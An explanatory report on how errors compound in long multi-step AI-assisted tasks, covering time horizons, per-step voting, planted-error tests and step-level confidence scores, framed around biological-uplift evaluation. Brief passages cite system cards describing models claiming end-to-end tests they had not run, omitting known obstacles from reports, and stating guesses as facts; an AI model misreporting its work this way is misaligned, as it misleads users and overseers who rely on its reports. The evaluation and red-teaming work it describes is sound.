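Many tasks have no agreed list of steps whose success rates can be multiplied. Researchers can instead measure a task's length in time. METR, a research non-profit, records how long software tasks take skilled people and tests AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

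Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then decays exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is its 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task.

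The constant-rate model can be tested because it implies that the horizon for 80 per cent success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32 per cent, of the horizon for 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about 25 per cent, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The constant-rate curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

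People fit the pattern less well. Their success rate fell to about 50 per cent on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but the observed figure was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that a mixture of strong and weak participants would produce the same shape, for the same reason that the mixed group of users above does better than its average would suggest.

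In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. The curve has a shape parameter, which equals 1 when the failure rate is constant and was about 0.6 for AI agents. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, the two curves give these chances of success:

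| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

In the latest analysis, from November 2026, Zhao casts doubt on the revision by proving that curves of this kind can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder per minute than others, almost all successes at long durations come from the easier tasks. The combined curve then flattens, as it would if agents became more reliable during a task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

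Repeated runs of the same task give information about how much tasks differ in difficulty. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, two runs would both succeed as often as one. Zhao used how often both runs succeeded to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task.

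Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate falls within tasks. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis relies on assumptions that can't be tested with these data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. A rising rate could mean that errors build up, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Testing the same task at several lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

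The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and then climbs steadily. There is also little data on long tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and a laboratory protocol can take days.

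The half-life model is a convenient first guess for tasks close in length to those on which someone has measured success. Extrapolating to much longer or shorter tasks is risky in both directions, as the 6 and 20 per cent figures for a four-hour task show. Applying a horizon from one kind of work to another is also risky. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50 per cent horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Such tasks may also be easier in other ways, but the gap is consistent with the repair formula, which predicts longer horizons when an agent can see its own mistakes.

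### Voting at every step

If a model can catch almost every error as it happens, it can complete an extremely long chain of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in 1,000 moves, the chance of getting them all right in a single attempt is effectively zero.

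The researchers used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move, and showed it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. They sampled answers for each move until one had appeared three more times than any other, and accepted that one. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

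Voting works because independent mistakes rarely outvote the right answer. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, then requiring a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, voting gives the wrong result on about one step in a billion, so a million-step chain succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. In the mixed chain, the same rule would raise the success rate of each hard step from 70 to 93 per cent and that of the whole chain from 14.5 to 68 per cent. This would take about 78 step attempts in all.

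Those gains depend on independent errors. If a model has a 70 per cent success rate on a hard step because it always answers seven in ten such questions correctly and always gets the other three wrong, all the votes agree and voting doesn't help. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move failed both times. Even in their uniform puzzle, a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues got only a marginal gain from majority voting on their running-sum task. This may be because their voters shared the same long history, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave each call a clean start.

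The puzzle was also favourable in other ways. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, and software could immediately check whether two answers were identical. Extra answers were cheap and could be generated in parallel, and no disk moved until the vote was over.

A laboratory step has few of these advantages. Each attempt uses material and working time, and may alter or destroy the sample the next attempt needs. At Los Alamos, participants had to wait overnight to see whether a day's work had succeeded. The voting rule needs an average of about six attempts at a step with a 70 per cent success rate, so voting on a day-long step would take most of a week if the attempts ran one after another. Running several samples side by side saves time, but they share the same ingredients, equipment and worker, so one mistake can spoil them all. The worker also cannot always count the votes, because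 two samples may look alike when only one is sound.

Re-sampling a model's written instructions for a laboratory step is much easier than repeating the step itself. Comparing several versions can remove occasional slips if someone can judge whether differently worded instructions are equivalent. It can't remove a misconception that appears in every version or supply the manual skill to carry out the instructions. An evaluator can therefore allow for voting among versions in the written part of a chain, but should use success rates from actual laboratory work for the physical part.

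## Finding out which errors go unnoticed

The repair formula depends on the share of errors that someone notices in time, which can't be worked out from an end-to-end success rate. A 60 per cent success rate over 20 steps could come from a user who rarely makes mistakes and repairs none, or from one who makes twice as many and repairs half of them. If neither could see their mistakes, the second user's success rate would fall to 36 per cent, while the first user's would not change. To predict results in a new setting, evaluators therefore have to measure directly which errors people notice.

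### Why an error stays silent

Some errors go unnoticed at first because their effects appear late. Dough made with dead yeast looks normal while the baker kneads and shapes it, but an hour or more later it hasn't risen. By then there are several possible causes, including the yeast, a cold kitchen and too much salt.

Other errors would show at once if anyone had a test for them. A baker without an oven thermometer can't tell that the oven runs cold. An unreliable test can be worse than none if the user trusts it too much. Suppose one batch in ten is bad, and all the good batches pass a test, but so do 40 per cent of the bad ones. A batch that passes still has about a 4 per cent chance of being bad, and a user who takes the pass as proof will stop looking for errors. Overnight growth was a test of this kind at Los Alamos, where two samples passed it but turned out to contain no protein.

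A bad result can also look exactly like a good one, as salt looks like sugar. Sometimes the difference is visible, but the user doesn't know what a correct result looks like. A pastry chef can tell at a glance whether a thin custard needs five more minutes or has already failed, but someone who has never made custard can't.

One person can therefore notice an error that another would miss. An evaluator should record who could have noticed it and with what equipment, because the remedy depends on both. The baker can solve the oven problem with a thermometer, but the novice with the thin custard needs advice.

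### Fast feedback in software, slow feedback in cell culture

Many software failures are obvious immediately. A program with a typing error stops and prints a message, and a programmer can rerun tests in seconds at almost no cost. But in cell culture (growing cells in a dish or flask), someone can contaminate a sample on Monday and see nothing wrong until later in the week.

The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how slowly the results of such work appear. To pass the cell culture task, novices had to move growing cells to fresh containers three times in a row and keep more than 85 per cent of them alive. They could try as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. If a mistake shows within one session, there is time for up to 39 attempts one after another, but if it takes ten sessions to show, there is time for only three. With a 25 per cent chance of success per attempt, three attempts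 give a 58 per cent chance of at least one success, while 39 make success almost certain.

The AI group passed this task about six days sooner than the internet group. They may have made fewer mistakes or noticed them earlier, but completion times can't show which. In another of the trial's tasks, where a wrong request for materials produces no error message, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

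Software work has silent errors too, and a common one is the false belief that a step succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 includes cases from the company's own work in which the model reported a software release as healthy without sufficient checks, and claimed to have tested something end to end when it had not. The later *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model still often stated guesses as facts, even when they were easy to check. Such errors go unnoticed because nobody runs the check, even when it takes little effort.

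OpenAI found a related problem in November 2026. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, both are more likely to omit known obstacles when they report their work. For example, a missing file would be a visible error to the model, which receives the failure message, but a silent one to a user who reads only the final report. A log that records only whether "someone" noticed an error would not show this difference.

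### Planting errors to see who finds them

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known errors in a harmless protocol and record who finds them. The evaluator starts with a protocol that works, changes a few steps, and confirms with specialists or a trial run that each change ruins the result. The evaluator doesn't tell readers whether the protocol contains errors, or how many. Readers mark the steps they think are wrong, explain why, and propose a correction. The explanation shows whether they recognized the error or guessed, and the correction shows whether they could fix it.

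Some of the protocols should contain no errors, and others should contain harmless changes, because a reader who distrusts everything will find every planted error. Suppose a reader catches 80 per cent of wrong steps but also marks 10 per cent of sound ones. In a 20-step protocol with one error, that reader marks on average 0.8 wrong steps and 1.9 sound ones, so only about 30 per cent of the marks are on real errors. If the protocol has no errors, the reader still raises at least one false alarm 88 per cent of the time. False alarms use up time and may lead a user to change a step that was right.

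The result also depends heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. These invented figures show how novices and specialists might do on a recipe for iced cupcakes:

| Change to the recipe | Novices who mark it | Specialists who mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes icing for 12 cupcakes, but a later step ices 24 | 80% | 90% |
| Leaves out the instruction to let the cakes cool before icing | 30% | 80% |
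| Gives a plausible but wrong amount of baking powder | 10% | 70% |
| Harmless change: lists the dry ingredients in a different order | 40% | 10% |

Averaged over the three real errors, novices catch 40 per cent and specialists 80 per cent. If eight of every ten planted errors were mismatched quantities, and the other two were one of each remaining kind, the averages would be 68 and 87 per cent, and the novices would look much more capable though their skill had not changed. Any careful reader can notice that two numbers don't match, but spotting a missing step or a plausible wrong amount requires knowing how the recipe should go. The evaluator should therefore plant errors in roughly the same proportions as they occur in the model's own drafts.

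Planted errors also help to estimate how many natural errors readers have missed. If readers find 15 of 20 planted errors and six natural ones, they seem to catch three quarters of the errors. That suggests there are eight natural errors in all, two of them still undiscovered. The estimate is too low if natural errors are harder to find than planted ones.

An evaluator who can't plant errors can estimate how many go unnoticed by comparing what two people find when they read the same protocol separately. Suppose Anna finds ten errors and Ben finds eight, with four on both lists. Anna found half of the errors Ben found, so her ten are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 14, leaving about six unnoticed. This method fails when both readers are unable to see the same kinds of error, because those errors never enter the calculation.

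Small tests give imprecise estimates of detection rates. A group that finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. For a chain of 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, that interval implies an end-to-end success rate between 58 and 89 per cent, assuming the user repairs every error they detect.

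Reading tests measure only what people notice on paper. To study errors in the physical work, the evaluator needs people to carry out the protocol, perhaps with a planted fault such as a mislabelled bottle of a harmless solution. The evaluator logs when each error occurred and who first noticed it. An error found only at the final test counts as unnoticed if it is too late to fix by then. Asking participants at every step whether anything seems wrong gives a fuller log but also makes them look harder than they otherwise would, so some participants should work without those prompts.

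### What models find in laboratory protocols

Ivanov's BioLP-bench, released in 2024, applied this method to language models. A model reads a common biology protocol and must identify the mistake that would make the experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. There are no answer options, and another model grades the response. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives BioLP-bench scores for four open-weight models from 2025, ranging from 12.5 per cent for Qwen3-Coder to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

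Newer models score far higher on an unpublished test that Anthropic uses, in which a model must detect and fix errors in molecular biology protocols and may search the web. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reports scores of 70.2 per cent for that model, 66.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 56.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ, so the gap between 25 and 70 per cent does not measure progress. Even the best of these models fell well short of a perfect score when its only task was to find and fix errors.

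*LabCompiler* (2026) introduces a benchmark closer to a user's situation. The system receives a flawed protocol without a list of possible corrections, and it must fix the errors without changing the rest. Some errors are planted, such as an unsuitable temperature, a deleted step or sample numbers that don't match. Others are natural errors that specialists marked in protocols written by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Including natural errors guards against the test being easy only because the planted errors are crude. But the natural set can contain only errors that the specialists noticed.

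*BioPRM* (2026) tests three skills separately. It asks a model whether a named step is correct, whether the whole protocol contains an error, and what kind of error a named step contains, given that it is wrong. The whole-protocol question is the most realistic, since nobody tells a real user which step to suspect. For a named step, the model must answer "correct" unless it has a sufficient basis for calling the step wrong. That instruction should reduce false alarms but increase missed errors, so a model might catch more errors if the evaluator asked it to be suspicious.

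Errors can also enter when someone adapts a protocol that works. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) contains 149 tasks built from changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. A correct change has to allow for later steps, so a bad one can look fine at the step where the scientist makes it and cause problems later. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. A model can lose points for many reasons, so these scores don't measure how often models detect errors.

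### Who caught the errors in Anthropic's red-teaming

A model that can find an error may still not act on it. Anthropic has outside specialists red-team its models, or try to get dangerous help from them, to learn what the models can do. One team found that Claude Mythos 5 often detected scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, without advising the user to reconsider. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* lists this among the model's main weaknesses.

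A test that asks a model to look for errors would therefore overstate how many it points out in ordinary use. Suppose a model identifies 80 per cent of flaws when asked to check but mentions only 30 per cent unprompted. Suppose also that a chain has 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and that users repair every error they hear about. A user who always asks for a check would then complete the chain 82 per cent of the time, and one who never asks would complete it 49 per cent of the time. An evaluator can measure the gap between prompted and unprompted reporting by planting the same flaws in two sets of requests and asking for a check in only one of them.

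The red-team results for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 fit this pattern. The model's initial plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles, but it readily revised them when challenged. This may be why, as mentioned earlier, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often. However, people who know what to challenge usually know more about the subject, so they might have caught the same errors without the model. Giving novices a fixed list of challenges would show how much of the benefit comes from challenging the model and how much from expertise. Anthropic found that better prompting and software around the model reduced these weaknesses somewhat, which suggests that challenging it accounts for part of the benefit.

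Some mistakes took significant expertise to catch. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented what a real paper had found. A novice can check that a paper exists, but would need familiarity with the field to notice that the model had misread it. Some figures were also guesses. Anthropic concluded that both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 missed how errors compound across a many-step programme, so a user can't rely on either model to warn that small risks are adding up.

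Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Among teams using Mythos 5.1, those with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher than those with a general biologist. The specialists' remaining advantage came from spotting small technical points, including a trade-off that the model had not flagged. But the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, so missing such points did not always lower a team's scores much, at least in a planning exercise.

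With Mythos 5 three months earlier, two of the three general teams had instead beaten all three specialist teams. If both kinds of team were equally good, general teams would take the top two of six places by chance one time in five. Groups this small can't show how much specialist expertise helps. Individual experts also disagree. Three chemists rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the other gave it a 0.

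A panel is good at finding kinds of error that nobody thought to test for. It can't measure a detection rate unless someone knows the total number of errors, because it can count only the ones its members notice. Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs from the Mythos 5 evaluations would work, so an error that every reviewer missed would have gone undetected. The red-teamers also generally used earlier versions of the models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the version of Mythos 5.1 that the red-teamers tested.

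### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, also tried for years to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for their 2011 study *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*. When an attack harmed nobody, the group could tell that something had gone wrong, but not at which step. Secrecy limited the number of people who could have pointed out a mistake. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the group's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and assessed them. Aum's history shows that a group with money, time and scientifically trained members can persist without learning why it fails. One case can't establish how often this happens,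 or whether Aum would have succeeded with better feedback, since the group had other problems too. The account of what went wrong is also uncertain, because it rests partly on what members remembered many years later.

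## Testing whether a model's confidence picks out its wrong steps

Users who can't tell which step went wrong could still find it quickly if the model had given that step a low confidence rating. To test whether a model gives its wrong steps low ratings, an evaluator needs a confidence score for every step and someone who hasn't seen the scores to judge which steps are wrong. The result depends on where the scores come from and how the evaluator compares them with the judgements.

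### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to write a percentage beside each step. Anyone who can use the model can do this, but it fails if the model gives nearly every step 95 per cent. In a variant called P(true), the evaluator asks the model whether a step is correct and records the probability it assigns to the answer "true". Many commercial models don't output that probability.

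An evaluator can also request the same protocol many times, in separate sessions, and measure how often the answers agree. This too needs only ordinary access, but it costs more, and a person or a program has to judge whether differently worded steps mean the same thing. If a model writes a cake recipe 20 times, and 18 versions bake the cake at 180°C and two at 240°C, the two odd versions get a low score. But as with voting, if all 20 call for a tablespoon of salt, agreement is perfect and the mistake goes undetected. A sound method can also score low merely because it is unusual.

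Someone with access to the model's internals can measure its confidence by the probability it gave each word as it wrote. But a familiar phrase gets a high probability even when it is false, and a correct but unusual step can get a low one. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a step is right. Only the developer can train one for a closed model, and it needs examples already labelled right or wrong.

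A separate scorer is a second model that reads the steps and rates them. It uses only the first model's text, but its training needs labelled steps, and in laboratory work each label may require an expert's time or an experiment. A scorer can also fail on work unlike its training examples.

### Four measures on ten steps

Suppose two scorers rate the same ten-step protocol, in which steps 4 and 8 are wrong.

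| Step | Outcome | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | right | 93% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 95% | 96% |
| 4 | wrong | 80% | 54% |
| 5 | right | 91% | 99% |
| 6 | right | 99% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 94% | 52% |
| 8 | wrong | 96% | 56% |
| 9 | right | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | right | 97% | 97% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator groups the steps by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of steps that are right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Scorer Y gives four steps confidence scores in the fifties, averaging 53 per cent, and half of them are right. It gives six steps scores in the nineties, averaging 97 per cent, and all are right. Both gaps are 3 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.03.

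The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right step counts as 1 and a wrong step as 0, so a lower score is better. Scorer X gave 96 per cent confidence to step 8, which was wrong, and this adds 0.96², or 0.92, to the total before averaging. Its 99 per cent for step 6, which was right, adds only 0.0001.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of wrong steps flagged against the share of right steps flagged as the flag level rises. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Eight right steps and two wrong ones make 16 pairs, of which scorer X orders 11 correctly and scorer Y orders 12.

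The last measure is the share of wrong steps a user finds by checking a fixed number of steps, starting with the lowest-rated. For comparison, the table includes a scorer that rates every step at 80 per cent, so it picks out wrong steps no better than random.

| Measure | Scorer X | Scorer Y | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.16 |
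| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wrong steps found with two flags | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 20% on average |
| Wrong steps found with four flags | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 40% on average |

Scorer Y beats scorer X on ECE, Brier score and AUROC, yet a user who can check only two steps finds an error with X and none with Y. A user who can check four should prefer Y. Evaluators should therefore report the share of wrong steps found within the number of checks the user can make, or for several such numbers if they don't know it. AUROC is a useful summary of the whole ranking, but a user with two checks uses only the two lowest-confidence steps. Calibration instead helps the user decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

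AUROC can also mislead when the evaluator pools steps from many protocols. Imagine a set of ten-step protocols in which half are easy and contain no errors, and half are hard and contain two errors each. A scorer that gives 90 per cent to every step of an easy protocol and 60 per cent to every step of a hard one gets a pooled AUROC of 0.78, but it can't locate an error because its ratings are the same within each protocol. Calculating AUROC within each protocol and then averaging avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues add that output length confounds AUROC. If long steps are wrong more often, a score that only tracks length looks informative, so confidence should outperform a simple rule such as flagging the longest steps.

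A single score for the whole answer has the same flaw as the scorer in the recipe example, because it gives every step the same rating. A user can use it to decide which of several drafts to distrust, but not which steps in a draft to check. Good step scores also don't always combine into a good score for the whole answer. Suppose two steps are each right 90 per cent of the time and always fail together. Confidence of 90 per cent in each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 81 per cent, although both steps succeed together 90 per cent of the time.

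Ten steps are enough to illustrate the arithmetic, but a real test needs far more because the number of wrong steps limits its precision. At a step success rate of 95 per cent, a 20-step protocol contains one wrong step on average, so collecting 100 wrong steps takes about 100 protocols. If flags catch 60 of those wrong steps, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share caught still runs from about 50 to 70 per cent.

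### Stepwise and whole-answer scores compared

In November 2025, *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* compared the two approaches using a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model. The model solved school arithmetic problems from GSM8K with a calculator, in about five steps each, and answered linked questions about passages from CoQA, an average of 13.5 per passage. GPT-5 labelled the answers right or wrong, and the researchers manually reviewed 100 samples per task and found more than 96 per cent of the labels accurate. The table gives the AUROC for five of the methods.

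| Source of confidence | Arithmetic, whole answer | Arithmetic, by step | Dialogue, whole answer | Dialogue, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Word probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Separately trained scorer | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

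Scoring by step was better for every method on the dialogues, but not on the arithmetic. GPT-4.1 mini judged complete solutions much better than separate steps, perhaps because a wrong total is easier to spot when the whole calculation is visible. Word probabilities did worse than chance on arithmetic steps. The researchers suspect that the calculator results inserted into the model's text distorted the probabilities.

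Stated confidence was the weakest source overall. On arithmetic steps, it could catch at most 10 per cent of errors unless it flagged every step. The trained scorer could catch 90 per cent of errors while wrongly flagging 31 per cent of correct arithmetic and 17 per cent of correct dialogue. The scorer reached an AUROC of 0.940 on questions about real patients' clinical notes, the closest of these tasks to professional scientific work. That dataset is private, so nobody else can repeat the test.

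Step scores are most useful when nearly every long answer contains a mistake. The model answered 81 per cent of the dialogue questions correctly but got every question right in only 16 per cent of dialogues, so a warning that a dialogue contains an error somewhere would add little. Step scores can also reveal errors when the final answer is correct. In 60 of 879 arithmetic problems, the model reached the right answer through faulty steps. The trained scorer caught 60 per cent of these cases when it scored each step and 37 per cent when it scored the whole answer, while stated confidence in each step caught none.

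The researchers describe flagging a whole response if any step looks suspicious. Their figures may therefore reflect how well the method detects flawed responses more than how well it locates the flaw.

### Finding the wrong step by comparing solutions

*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether low confidence scores fall on wrong steps. Three open models each wrote 20 solutions per question to school arithmetic, competition mathematics and problems that combine facts from several passages. A step scored high if it matched steps that recurred in the solutions with correct final answers. One version of the method measures only how similar the steps are, while another trains a small network that also uses how they depend on one another.

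Across the nine combinations of model and task, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 and was the highest of any method in seven. P(true) did about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.53. But on GPT-4 solutions that people had labelled step by step, the best similarity method reached 0.82 and the network reached 0.66.

The network was often poorly calibrated, but this matters less for locating errors. On the passage questions, one model's word-level uncertainty was better calibrated than the network (ECE of 0.10 against 0.18) but worse at picking out errors (AUROC of 0.61 against 0.81). A user deciding where to check would therefore do better with the network.

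The researchers also had people identify the wrong step in 50 failed solutions from each of two models. The step the network scored lowest matched the one people had picked in 30 of 50 solutions for Phi-4-reasoning and 40 of 50 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This is the most useful kind of result for a user who can check only one step. The samples are small, so the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 45 to 74 per cent for Phi-4-reasoning and 66 to 90 per cent for the DeepSeek model. The test also used only solutions already known to be wrong.

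Errors were common in these data, which kept false alarms low. When the researchers flagged the lowest-scoring fifth of steps, only 15 to 22 per cent of the flagged steps were correct. This is possible only if at least about one step in six was wrong. In a 20-step protocol with a single error, flagging the lowest fifth marks four steps, and at least three of them are correct however good the ranking is.

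The main results also depend on knowing which final answers are correct. When Liu and colleagues instead treated each model's most common answer as correct, the AUROC on the passage questions stayed at 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning, whose most common answers were usually right. It fell from 0.65 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose most common answers were usually wrong. Agreement is a weak substitute for known answers when a model tends to repeat the same mistake, because other solutions are then judged against that mistake.

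Step scores can also guide corrections. The researchers gave models passage questions they had already answered wrongly and let them try again once. In some attempts they told the model only that its final answer was wrong, while in others they also showed it its earlier steps and their confidence scores. The scores raised the rate of successful correction by up to 13.5 per cent. In every attempt, though, the model knew it had failed, and someone halfway through a laboratory protocol usually lacks that information.

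### Good calibration without good discrimination

Two other papers from 2026 scored whole answers, and both show that calibration can improve much more than discrimination. In *Confidence over Time* (January 2026), Mao, Venkat and colleagues divided each answer into segments and averaged the word probabilities in each one. They then looked for patterns in how confidence rose and fell across the segments, and turned these into one score for the answer. They tested the method on three open models, using questions on mathematics, science, causal reasoning and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks.

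For Qwen3-8B on the causal questions, the method's ECE was 0.035, compared with 0.200 for average word probability. But in a test of how many patterns to use, the best setting had an ECE of 0.020 and an AUROC of only 0.617. Patterns that marked wrong answers were similar across subjects, while those that marked right answers varied more. This suggests that a scorer built for one subject might detect some failures in another, although patterns from the same subject generally worked better. The method can't locate an error because its final score discards the positions of the doubtful segments.

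*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning through a question. The first rating had to match how often the model succeeded over several attempts at the question, and the second had to match whether this particular answer was right. The training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results on similar problems for the smaller of the two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

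| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 76% | 0.208 | 0.644 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 79% | 0.211 | 0.502 |
| Also rewarded for accurate confidence, before and after | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model slightly more accurate but made its stated confidence useless for finding mistakes. Rewarding accurate confidence as well restored its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement did not fully carry over to graduate-level science questions, where the small model's ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.093 but its AUROC stayed at about 0.58. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.73. Finlay and colleagues also report a training method that gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC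 of 0.508 on the mathematics problems, so its confidence was very well calibrated but did not help a user identify which answers to doubt.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) applies step-level confidence estimates to AI agents. It breaks the claim that an agent completed its task into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the record of the run, and combines the estimates. On three agent benchmarks, the combined score was better calibrated than the agent's stated confidence, repeated sampling or the internal signals of a substitute model. As with the other whole-answer scores, better calibration doesn't establish whether the smaller claims with low confidence are the false ones.

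### What these experiments leave open about laboratory work

Someone can check the answer to a mathematics, dialogue or tool task in seconds. A laboratory step is harder to label because it may be right over a range of values, or right with one piece of equipment and wrong with another, and confirming that it is right may take days of experimental work. The methods with the best results depend most on labels for individual steps, so they would be expensive to reproduce in a laboratory and might perform worse there.

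Scoring each written step can also miss some of a protocol's errors. A step the model left out has no score, so it can't be flagged, although comparing several versions may reveal it if some include it. Two steps can also be incompatible even if each is sound, like the mismatched icing quantities in the cupcake recipe. An evaluator should record missing steps and mismatches separately, and count them as unflagged errors unless a flag led the user to them.

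The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones might rate their steps better. So although there is good evidence that confidence can locate errors in short reasoning tasks, it is not enough to estimate how many wrong steps a leading model would flag in a long laboratory protocol.

### Uniform confidence in hazardous domains

Reports from experts who tested leading models on biology and chemistry are less encouraging. Over a dozen specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview on biological risks, and Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* lists poor confidence calibration among the weaknesses they found. As mentioned earlier, they complained that the model stated speculation as confidently as established steps. Several also felt that the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly because errors are hard to recognise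 outside one's own field.

The June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar problem in chemistry. The model showed the same confidence in a derived quantity whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented the figure. Testers could tell the difference only by recalculating the figure themselves.

These findings are expert impressions. Anthropic doesn't report how many steps were right or wrong at each level of confidence, so nobody can calculate an AUROC from them. The testers were also describing how the model's answers sounded. A model that writes everything in the same assured tone might still give different percentages if asked to rate each step. The panels can also be small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the human-run tests of that later model may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of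 them for chemistry.

### Missing knowledge or missing expression

A model may sound equally sure of everything because it has no internal signal that separates invented figures from sourced ones. Or it may have such a signal, but the signal doesn't affect the wording of its answers. Sampling, a probe or further training could recover the signal only if it exists. If it does, an uplift estimate based on the model's ordinary tone could understate the help available to a user who samples repeatedly.

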